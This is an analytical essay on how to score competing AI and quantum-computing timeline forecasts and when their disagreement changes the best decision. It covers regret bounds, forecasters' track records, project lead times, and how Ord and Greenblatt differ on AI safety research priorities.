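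An average score can hide cases where two forecasters should make opposite decisions. Kokotajlo's latest estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was above 50%, and Erdil's was about 20%. If Kokotajlo's number is taken as exactly 50%, each expects to beat the other's Brier score by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the explosion came by then. Kokotajlo should buy it, because he would expect to gain $20 million, and Erdil should not, because he would expect to lose $10 million. If it cost $10 million, both should buy it, and at $60 million neither should. The 0.09 is an average over many switch points where they should make the same decision and a minority where they should make opposite ones.

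Ehm and colleagues therefore recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against θ, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for every decision of this kind. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the cost of the precaution. A forecaster is sure to be at least as good for every such decision if they know everything the other knows and both use their information perfectly, but few real forecasters meet these conditions.

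The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, such as arrival by next year or by the year after, so the choice of time axis determines how much each deadline counts. If time is measured in years, the decade from year 30 to year 40 counts ten times as much as the year from 1 to 2. In log time, that single year counts as much as the two decades from year 20 to year 40. A research funder with many short projects has reason to prefer log time, while a pension fund might prefer years. Neither version gives extra weight to the deadline that matters for a particular decision.

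### A limit on regret

Average scores cannot rule out a decision reversal, but the loss it can cause is limited when the two forecasts are close enough. The limit depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any one event. This distance equals one minus the forecasts' overlap.

Let P and Q be two forecasts, and suppose that the payoffs of every option, for every possible arrival date, lie within a range of width B. Option a is best by P and option b is best by Q. The regret, by P, of choosing b is

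regret = E_P[payoff of a] − E_P[payoff of b],

where E_P is the expected value by forecast P. Replacing P with Q changes the expected payoff of any single option by at most B × TV, where TV is the total variation distance. It can therefore change a's lead over b by at most twice that. By Q, a has no lead, since b is best. So a's lead by P is at most

regret ≤ 2B × TV.

The logarithmic score leads to a related limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the amount by which someone who believes P expects to beat Q's logarithmic score, measured in natural logarithms. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality states that TV is at most √(KL/2), which gives

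regret ≤ B√(2·KL).

For two lognormal forecasts with the same σ and medians that differ by a factor of k, the KL divergence is (ln k)²/(2σ²). The limit on regret is then B × (ln k)/σ, where B is the stakes and σ is the width of the forecasts. The log gap, ln k, therefore limits the regret when B and σ are known, but it doesn't determine the best choice by itself.

With medians of 4 and 13 years and σ = 1, KL is 0.69, which happens to be one bit. The total variation distance is 0.44, so the regret is at most 0.89B. That is nearly useless, since regret can never exceed B anyway, and the limit based on KL is 1.18B, which is no help at all. If the medians are only 25% apart, the limit based on TV falls to 0.18B. The table shows how it depends on σ, with 1.26 the width of Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast:

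| Ratio of medians | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.58B | 0.18B | 0.14B |
| 2 | no limit below B | 0.54B | 0.43B |
| 3.25 | no limit below B | 0.89B | 0.72B |

Actual regret can come close to these limits. Suppose two forecasters must bet on whether the milestone will arrive within 13 years, and a correct bet pays B. The forecaster with a median of 13 years is indifferent, so might bet against it. The forecaster with a median of four years (and σ = 1) thinks arrival by then is 88% likely, so by that forecast the bet loses 0.76B in expected value. For medians 25% apart, the worst-case regret is within 1% of the limit.

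The guarantee is reassuring only if B is small. Outcomes that no option can affect cancel out, so B needs to cover only the difference that the choice makes. If that difference is $10 billion, two forecasters whose medians are 25% apart could still face a regret of up to $1.8 billion, or 18% of the stakes, which is a lot for a decision that might affect whether a catastrophe happens.

### What track records can settle

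Scoring rules may also show whose forecasts deserve more trust. The 2022 tournament is the largest test so far that bears on AI, with 169 participants and 38 of its 172 questions resolved. Its AI questions covered the Olympiad and three tests of language models. On one of these tests, a set of competition maths problems called MATH, superforecasters gave the actual result a 9.3% chance and experts gave it 21.4%. Averaged over all four AI questions, the logarithmic scores are 3.7 bits for the superforecasters and 2.2 for the experts.

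That gap would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent. They were far from independent, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models drove all four results. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend.

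In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of his fellow panelists were less bullish, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July.

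The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. If so, the researchers forecast a wait of 29 years and the actual wait was less than two, so they were off by a factor of about 17. That is more than the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's 2023 medians, which differed by a factor of ten. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027.

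Todd blames his errors partly on the choice of scale. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a log scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had also placed many forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster one.

Most of these comparisons are between a median forecast and the outcome. They show the direction of the error, but not whether the forecaster was suitably uncertain. Forecasters also didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a test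 of fixing software bugs, its forecasters expected 88%, but the result was 81%.

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* by the ratio of actual to predicted progress. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. By October, Todd put it at 70–90%, which made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts in his comparison.

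The grade depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse method, gave 75% or 84%. Simply stretching the scenario's timeline in proportion puts superintelligence at about the start of 2030 for a pace of 58% and in mid 2028 for a pace of 84%, a difference of about a year and a half.

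The choice of benchmark matters as much. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. Naam instead compared the scenario with work inside AI companies, and found that the scenario's 80% horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

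The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 began to look too low while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, already above the public's forecast. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach the experts' median in about 16 days. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach almost seven hours by the end of December, twice what the experts expected.

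Longer horizons are harder to score because METR is running out of hard tasks to test models on. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought over 100 hours more likely. The 95% interval for the best model then ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contained her whole original range. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and nearly all of her original range is above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues describe AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

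Even with better measurements, a larger problem would remain, because short-range accuracy may reveal little about long-range judgment. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. One of the unresolved questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will score 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will score only 0.12 bits better than the experts. In most cases, the fact that an event hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about when it will.

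This holds even for forecasts with medians as far apart as 4 and 13 years. With σ = 1, the first gives a 61% chance that the milestone will take more than three years, and the second gives 93%. Three years without arrival therefore shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.5. If many independent milestones had forecasts like these, it would take four or five arrivals, on average, to favour one forecaster by 20 to 1, or about 120 if the medians were 25% apart. But AGI will arrive at most once, and the safety decisions have to be made before it does.

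Forecasters can learn from nearer milestones instead, but then they have to decide how an error in a short-range forecast should change their long-range one. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in about four years and AGI in about 24. Suppose the eight-hour horizon takes one year. If the error is a fixed three years, their date for AGI should move from 2050 to 2047. If it is a factor of four, the date should move to 2032. An expert who thinks the remaining obstacles have little to do with software tasks could reasonably keep the date at 2050. The short-range score is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't resolve the long-range disagreement.

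A near-term surprise changes a forecaster's views more if their model ties it to later events. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, for a penalty of at least 4.6 bits. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. After the surprise, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The evidence was uncertain, since METR put the overall acceleration at about two but would not have been surprised by any value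 from 1.3 to 3. A forecaster who doubts that faster research leads quickly to superhuman researchers could accept the same estimate and revise much less.

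## Testing whether the best choice changes

People who have to act before anyone knows which timeline was right can still work out whether the disagreement affects their decision. The test takes five steps:

1. List the options, and how long each one takes to have its effect.
2. Write down what each option would be worth for every possible arrival date.
3. Find the switch point, where the best option changes.
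4. See whether the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of it.
5. Compute the regret in both directions.

If option a is worth u(a, t) when the milestone arrives at time t, and a forecast gives that time the probability density f(t), then

expected payoff of a = ∫ u(a, t) f(t) dt,

and the forecaster should choose the option with the largest expected payoff.

Considering too few options can make a disagreement look more important than it is. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord imagines a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, but long enough to prepare an evacuation. If earthworks were the only option, the mayor would have to decide which experts to believe. Since evacuation is also an option, the town should prepare for it whichever experts are right,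 and their disagreement affects only whether to build the earthworks.

### A five-year project

Suppose a researcher can choose between a quick project, worth 1 for certain, and a five-year project, worth V if the milestone comes after it is finished and nothing otherwise. These numbers, like the others in this example, are only illustrations. Two colleagues give the researcher lognormal forecasts with medians of 4 and 13 years, both with σ = 1. For a forecast with median m, the chance that the long project finishes in time is

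P(T > 5) = Φ(ln(m/5)/σ),

which is 41% for the 4-year forecast and 83% for the 13-year one.

The long project is therefore worth 0.41V on average under the 4-year forecast and 0.83V under the 13-year forecast. It beats the quick project if V is above 2.4 under the first forecast, or above 1.2 under the second. The two colleagues should recommend different projects only if V is between those values. Both should recommend the quick project if V is below 1.2 and the long one if V is above 2.4.

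If V is 1.5, the long project is worth 0.62 under the 4-year forecast, so choosing it loses 0.38. Under the 13-year forecast it is worth 1.25, so choosing the quick project loses 0.25. Both losses are far below the general limit on regret, which is about 1.3 here. The two losses are equal when V is about 1.6. Above that, the 13-year forecaster would lose more by following the 4-year forecaster's advice than the reverse.

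The switch point can also be stated as a median, which is 7.7 years when V is 1.5 and σ is 1. Forecasters with medians of 8 and 80 years should then both choose the long project, despite the tenfold difference. Forecasters with medians of 7 and 8.5 years should choose differently, but each expects to lose only about 0.05 by making the other's choice. The test has a fifth step because a change in the best choice can matter very little.

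Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book. In the Forethought essay, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. To match a quick alternative, the book would need to be 1.25 times as valuable before that reduction. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

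### The same ratio at other distances

The table keeps the ratio between the two medians, and therefore the log gap, but moves both forecasts nearer or further away.

| Medians (years) | Chance that the five-year project finishes in time | Values of V for which the choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.6 | 1% and 13% | 7.7 to 94 |
| 4 and 13 | 41% and 83% | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| 20 and 65 | 92% and 99% | 1.01 to 1.09 |

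With medians of 20 and 65 years, the disagreement hardly matters. The forecasters choose differently only if the long project is between 1% and 9% more valuable than the quick one, and even then neither expects to lose as much as 0.09 by following the other's choice.

With medians of about six months and 20 months, both forecasters favor the quick project unless the long one is at least 7.7 times as valuable. Few projects are that much more valuable, though some may be. In the interview, Ord bases his case for long projects on ones that would have 10 or 100 times the impact, and these two forecasters disagree over most of that range. With medians this short, it is also doubtful to assume that the quick project is certain to pay off. If it took three months, the forecaster with the six-month median would give it only a 76% chance of finishing in time, and the two would disagree when the long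 project was between 7.4 and 71 times as valuable.

The formula depends only on the ratio of each median to the project's lead time, so the bottom row of the table also describes the original colleagues, with medians of 4 and 13 years, advising on a one-year project. The top row describes them advising on a 40-year project. Whether they have good reason to argue or almost none therefore depends on the project's lead time.

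Whether AGI is expected in 2027 or 2030 can change which project is the better choice, though Sarma and colleagues call the difference "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They may be right about the slow work of building government expertise, which their review mostly concerns. When they wrote in early 2026, those dates were roughly one and four years away. If forecasts with those medians have σ = 1, a two-year project has a 24% chance of finishing in time by the earlier forecast and a 76% chance by the later one. The forecasters should choose differently if the project is worth between 1.3 and 4.1 times as much as the quick alternative, a wider range than in the original example.

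### A lead-time test from cryptography

Cryptographers use a similar test to decide when to replace encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must switch before such computers exist, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it once the machine arrives. Mosca's inequality puts the point as a rule. If data must stay secret for X years, the switch takes Y years and the machine is Z years away, an organisation should act now if

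X + Y > Z.

The difficulty is choosing Z. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) surveyed 26 experts, whose answers put the chance of such a machine at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) fitted one curve to the upper ends of those ranges, which gives a median of 10.2 years, and another to the lower ends, which gives 14.8 years.

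Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for seven years and switching to new encryption takes five, for a total of 12 years. If a machine that can break the current encryption arrives in 10.2 years, the hospital should start now, but if it arrives in 14.8 years, the hospital can wait. The full forecasts differ less sharply, with a 58% chance that the machine arrives within 12 years under the early forecast and a 37% chance under the late one. If starting now costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the hospital should start under either forecast. The two forecasts call for different choices only if the cost is between 37% and 58% of the loss.

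Using a median in Mosca's inequality therefore means acting only when the danger is more likely than not, whatever the stakes. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, replaces the inequality with a rule to migrate once the probability of arrival passes a threshold. When the date is certain, this rule reduces to Mosca's inequality.

For some decisions, the probability threshold for acting is very low. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that a non-expert who listens to the experts cannot put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2030 below 1%, and that this is enough to justify acting because users want much better than even odds of being secure. By that standard, engineers who put the chance at 5% and 40% should make the same decision.

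Valsorda also describes a real change of forecast. In spring 2026, two papers sharply reduced the estimated size of the machine needed, and he moved his deadline for finishing the switch from 2035 to 2029. He counted 33 months to the new deadline, so the old one was about 105 months away. The ratio between them is 3.2, almost the same as the ratio between medians of 4 and 13 years.

This change reversed some of his decisions but not others. He still wants engineers to introduce quantum-resistant methods of exchanging keys immediately. Symmetric encryption, in which both sides share one secret key, needs no change by either date. His advice on digital signatures did change. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger, and Valsorda had spent months on a draft that advised engineers to take the time to redesign their protocols around them. A 2029 deadline leaves no time for that, so he now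 recommends putting the large signatures into the existing protocols. He also expects that some security features built into computer chips may miss the new deadline because hardware takes so long to replace, so he plans to rely on them less.

### When a log gap is harmless and when it matters

A log gap between two forecasts is harmless if the same option is best under both. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) examined when Bitcoin and Ethereum should replace their vulnerable signatures. In every adoption scenario it tried, a migration that started in 2026 would finish around 2029 to 2031, before even an early quantum computer in 2035. The migration failed only when it was delayed until around 2033 and the computer arrived early. Starting promptly is therefore the better choice whether someone expects the computer in 2035 or 2050. A computer in 2029 could still arrive before the migration finished.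 Starting early would remain better than starting late, but anyone relying on the "years to spare" would need to test that date too.

An option that is useful under both forecasts isn't necessarily the best under both. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build the capacity to evaluate AI systems, because it would be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They also acknowledge that money spent on preparation can't be spent on present problems. Testing whether the best choice changes therefore requires comparing the investment with those other uses.

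A wrong forecast also does less damage when the decision is easy to reverse. If a funder can cancel a grant after a month for a small fee, the funder loses at most the fee and a month's progress by following the wrong forecast. But the funder has to learn of the mistake in time. Ord thinks the uncertainty about transformative AI is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

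The gap also matters less when a project's value changes gradually with the milestone date. Suppose the five-year project produces useful results steadily, so that if the milestone arrives after two years, the researcher has gained two-fifths of V. The project's expected value rises to 0.70V under the 4-year forecast and 0.94V under the 13-year one. The forecasters now disagree only if V is between 1.07 and 1.43. If V is 1.5, where they disagreed before, both should choose the long project. A researcher who can't settle the timeline may be able to redesign the project so that it produces useful results in stages.

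Deadlines have the opposite effect. In the original example, a project is worth V if it finishes a week before the milestone and nothing if it finishes a week after. A modest change in the forecast can move a large share of probability from one side of the deadline to the other.

Such an error cannot be corrected after an irreversible step. Once a spy has recorded an encrypted message, upgrading the encryption later cannot protect it. Valsorda warns that if quantum computers arrive before a cryptocurrency has finished migrating, its developers may have to choose between leaving users exposed and locking them out of their own accounts.

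When a cost recurs every year, forecasts that differ by a fixed ratio can also imply very different total costs. Suppose an emergency team costs 0.1 a year until the milestone and then prevents a loss of 1. The team is worth keeping if the average wait is under ten years. With σ = 1, the average wait is 6.6 years for the 4-year median and 21 years for the 13-year median, so the first forecaster should keep the team and the second should not. At about the same ratio, both should keep it if the medians are 0.5 and 1.6 years, and neither should if they are 20 and 65 years.

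Shaw's study measures the yearly cost of leaving data unprotected and uses it to rank what to secure first in four public software systems. In a medical-record system, off-site backups should come ahead of a particular database link if the median date for the quantum computer is before about 2039, and behind it if the median is later, unless the planner barely discounts future losses. Shaw's two curves have medians of about 2036 and 2041, so the experts' range includes the date at which the ranking changes. Switching curves did not change the ranking in the other three systems. The arrival date accounted for only 3–17% of the variation in the estimated quantum cost of each system's key data, while the value of the data and the rate at which new data replaced old accounted for 73–91%. Shaw based the assumed inputs on public documents, so those shares may differ for real organisations, but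 the result is a good reason to estimate the payoffs before arguing about dates.

### How the test can mislead

Nobody can observe V, so it is easy to choose a value that gives the desired answer. In the example, the two forecasts favour different projects only when V is between 1.2 and 2.4, so a researcher could make both favour the long project by setting V at 2.5, or the quick one by setting it at 1.1. That range spans only a factor of two, and two honest researchers could easily differ by that much about the value of a project. Reporting the range of values for which each choice is best is therefore more informative than giving a single verdict.

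Arguments that one mistake would be worse than another are especially open to this problem. Sarma and colleagues describe the common view that preparing too late for AGI would be much worse than preparing too early, but object that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any spending on precaution. The harm from unprepared institutions is vivid, while some losses from acting early, such as research that nobody pursued, can't be counted and so are easy to leave out.

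Honest mistakes in the payoffs can matter as much. An early draft of Shaw's study overvalued two kinds of data in a national identity system about tenfold. Correcting this left the same data at the top of the list but made the order sensitive to the discount rate, the rate at which a planner reduces the weight of future losses. Shaw also redrew all the inputs thousands of times to simulate disagreement between analysts. In three of the four systems, that disagreement changed the ranking more than adding the quantum threat did.

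Under the forecast with a 4-year median, a five-year project with a V of 3 is worth 1.24, which is better than the quick project. Someone who ignores the forecast's tails and treats the median as a certain date makes a different kind of error, concluding that the five-year project is worthless however large V is. With narrower forecasts (σ of 0.3 instead of 1), the chances of finishing in time become 23% and 99.9%, and the colleagues disagree for any V from just over 1 to 4.4.

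The late tail can also distort the answer if a project's value keeps growing. Ord points out that the effects of a movement or research field can compound over many years, as with Giving What We Can, the charitable-giving organisation he co-founded. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If a project's value grew at any such constant rate until the milestone, its expected value would be infinite under every lognormal forecast, because the chance of a very long wait shrinks more slowly than the payoff grows. Every forecaster would then choose the project, even a forecaster whose median is six months. The calculation therefore needs a limit on growth, and Forethought notes that movements can fizzle out, drift in their values or lose their resources.

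### Actions that change the date

So far each forecaster has had one distribution of dates, whatever anyone does. But some actions bring the milestone forward or push it back. The expected payoff of option a is then

∫ u(a, t) f(t | a) dt,

where f(t | a) is the forecast if someone takes that action. The forecaster needs a separate distribution for each option.

Suppose the five-year project also produces a technique that makes AI systems more capable and brings the milestone forward by a year. The project now finishes in time only if the milestone would otherwise have been more than six years away. Its chance of doing so falls from 41% to 34% under the 4-year forecast and from 83% to 78% under the 13-year forecast, so the two forecasters now disagree when V is between 1.3 and 2.9. If V is 1.25, the 13-year forecaster should now prefer the quick project, although the long one was slightly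 better before. The earlier milestone also reduces the chance that any other five-year project starting at the same time will finish in time by the same five to seven percentage points, and the researcher's payoff doesn't include that loss.

An action that delays the milestone by a year has the opposite effect. It raises the chance that a five-year project finishes in time by nine percentage points under the 4-year forecast and by five under the 13-year one. The increase is three points with a median of 20 years and a quarter of a point with a median of 65. Two people can therefore agree about how long a policy would delay AI and still disagree about how much the delay is worth. They can also have the same timeline but disagree about whether the policy would work, and comparing their medians would not reveal that dispute.

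Publishing a forecast can change the date it predicts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a forecast of early arrival may speed AI up by attracting money and talent, while a forecast of late arrival may discourage investment. Forecasts can also make regulation seem more or less urgent. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different investments or policies. An official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

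### Different choices from the same forecast

People who agree about timelines can still have different switch points. Sarma and colleagues describe a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. In Shaw's identity system, registration packets rank first at low discount rates, but a database of personal details ranks above them at rates of 5% or more. Two officials with the same forecast for quantum computers but different discount rates could want to protect different data first.

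Leverage, or how much a unit of effort changes the outcome in a given scenario, can divide people in the same way. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2035 than if it arrives by the end of 2027. It therefore recommends multiplying each scenario's probability by the good one could do in it.

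Suppose a researcher and a funder both consider the 2027 and 2035 scenarios equally likely, and the future is 40% more valuable in the 2035 scenario. The researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by one in the 2035 scenario. The funder, who needs time to find good projects, could reduce it by one point in either. Because a one-point reduction in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as a 1.4-point reduction in the 2027 scenario, the researcher should prepare for 2027 and the funder for 2035.

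The researcher should switch to planning for the 2035 scenario only if the chance of the 2027 scenario falls below 41%. The funder should switch to planning for the 2027 scenario only if its chance rises above 58%. If both of their estimates lie between 41% and 58%, they could exchange forecasts and neither would change plans.

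## Choosing research priorities

Toby Ord and Ryan Greenblatt agree that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but they give AI safety researchers different advice. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argued that people working on AI risk probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results. Greenblatt replied that he agreed with the essay's apparent thesis, but that most people should focus on short timelines anyway.

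Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts are fairly close on a logarithmic scale. Ord's median for transformative AI was about 12 years away. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. The ratio of the two medians is 2.4, or a gap of 0.38 on a base-10 log scale, which is smaller than the gap between Kokotajlo's and Cotra's forecasts in 2023.

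### A five-year project under both forecasts

A five-year project that must finish before the forecast AI arrives keeps 80% of its value under Ord's forecast, as he calculated for a book, and 50% under Greenblatt's. This difference alone changes the project's expected value by a factor of 1.6. If a quick alternative is certain to be worth 1, Ord should choose the slow project when it would be worth more than 1.25 if finished in time, and Greenblatt when it would be worth more than 2. If it would be worth 1.5, Ord would expect to lose 0.2 by choosing the quick alternative, and Greenblatt would expect to lose 0.25 by choosing the slow project.

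Even this overstates the difference, because AI could automate AI research well before it is transformative in Ord's sense, which is roughly being able to take over the world or double the pace of science. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, allows a rough correction because it estimates about 1.75 years between two similar milestones. At the first, an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. At the second, AI outperforms the top human experts. If Ord's milestone comes 1.75 years after Greenblatt's, a five-year project is too late only if full automation arrives within 3.25 years. A lognormal curve through Greenblatt's two numbers gives that a 34% chance. The project then keeps 66% of its value, and the factor of 1.6 falls to 1.2.

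Ord has also considered a loss as large as Greenblatt's forecast implies. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he acknowledged that the risk of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a slow project by a fifth, or even by half. He still considered this a small loss for a project worth ten times the alternative. In general, a slow project worth V times the quick one remains the better choice until the chance that AI arrives first exceeds 1 − 1/V. This threshold is 67% for a project worth three times as much and 90% for one worth ten times as much.

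The margin matters because forecasts change. Early in 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and he warned that his numbers were still unstable. That revision cut the expected value of a project due at the end of 2028 by less than a fifth, since its chance of finishing in time fell from 85% to a little over 70%. After a much larger revision, to an 85% chance of transformative AI within five years, a five-year project would have to be worth nearly seven times as much as a quick one, if finished in time, to be the better choice.

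The forecasts differ more when the choice is between two kinds of specialised work. Suppose one kind is useful only if AI arrives within five years, the other is useful only if it arrives later, and each would bring the same benefit. Under Ord's forecast, the second kind has four times the expected benefit of the first, while under Greenblatt's the two are equal. The forecasts differ by a factor of four here because the choice depends on the odds of early arrival.

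### Leverage and transfer

Differences in leverage can outweigh those odds. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and suppose effort achieves L times as much in the early scenario as in the late one. Work aimed at early arrival is better if

p × L > 1 − p.

By Ord's forecast, L has to be above 4. By Greenblatt's, it only has to be above 1.

Greenblatt gives several reasons to think that leverage is greater if AI arrives soon, though he doesn't estimate how much greater. Fewer people have time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. Researchers can plan better for a world that resembles the present, and they may think more clearly about problems that are close and concrete. He also expects short timelines to be more dangerous, and he expects effort to achieve more in dangerous scenarios.

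That last reason depends on how high the risk is. If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases, a small increase in effort raises that chance in proportion to risk × (1 − risk). With a 30% risk of catastrophe in the early scenario and 10% in the late one, the same increase achieves 2.3 times as much in the early one. But if the risks are 95% and 70%, it achieves 4.4 times as much in the late one, because the early scenario is nearly hopeless. Greenblatt acknowledges that the argument is sensitive to his views on risk.

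He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives late, and doubts that work aimed at long timelines helps as much if AI arrives early. To include this transfer, suppose that in the late scenario, work aimed at early arrival achieves a fraction a of what work aimed at late arrival would. Suppose that in the early scenario, work aimed at late arrival achieves a fraction b of what work aimed at early arrival would. Aiming early is then better if

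pL + (1 − p)a > (1 − p) + pLb,

which means that L must exceed (1 − p)(1 − a) / (p(1 − b)).

If a is 60% and b is 20%, both thresholds halve, to 2 under Ord's forecast and 0.5 under Greenblatt's. With a leverage ratio of 3, Ord should then aim early even if his forecast stays the same. With these illustrative values, leverage and transfer together shift the balance by a factor of six, more than the factor of four between the forecasts.

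Some projects probably transfer between timelines much better than others. Forethought's note on leverage observes that direct work for short timelines builds a research community that could later turn to other problems. It also lists work that nobody can do at the last minute. For example, junior politicians take years to reach influential offices, and building a strong AI safety community in China would probably take a long time.

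The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

When the risk of takeover is higher, work to reduce it can achieve more, but work to improve a future without takeover achieves less, since those improvements count only if humanity keeps control. Forethought therefore recommends that people who can start direct work on takeover risk now focus on short timelines, and that funders focus closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests that people trying to improve a future without takeover plan for longer timelines, such as 2045. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his own view. He doesn't currently accept that a large share of work should go to improving such futures, or that this work has more leverage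 if AI arrives late, but he is very uncertain about both.

The estimates behind these recommendations are fragile. To estimate the value of the future, the note's two contributors each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of moral reflection. One got 0.21 if AI research is automated by 2027, 0.27 if by 2035 and 0.14 if by 2045, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both ranked 2035 highest, but they warned that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had repeated the exercise on another day.

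### The case for slow work

Ord accepts that focusing on short timelines has special advantages. He says that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that for some projects this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But slow work can be neglected too. He sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and suspects that the safety community may have gone past hedging against AI arriving early and begun to bet on it. He thinks governments, by contrast, pay far too little attention to early arrival.

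Compounding is a stronger reason for slow work. Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Ord estimates that launching it achieved thousands of times as much as giving alone would have. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Successful movements are easier to remember than failed ones, so these examples are weak evidence about the average project. Even ordinary growth can matter, though. At 10% a year, a movement grows by a factor of 1.6 in five years, which equals the difference between the two forecasts for a five-year project. At 25% a year, it grows by a factor of three.

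Ord also expects the world to be very different if AI arrives late. By 2035, American export controls may have driven China to build a strong chip industry of its own, and other companies may have replaced today's leaders. Unemployment caused by AI could make slowing AI down popular with voters. Investing in a European alternative to American AI would be pointless on a two-year timeline, but Ord says it could be the most important project on a ten-year one.

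Researchers also can't plan well for a changed world, as Greenblatt points out. Ord responds by favouring plans that don't depend on the details of today's world. He would be less willing to compromise his values to please the people who currently run governments and companies. He would also spend less time following AI news and avoid statements that would discredit the field if AI took longer than expected.

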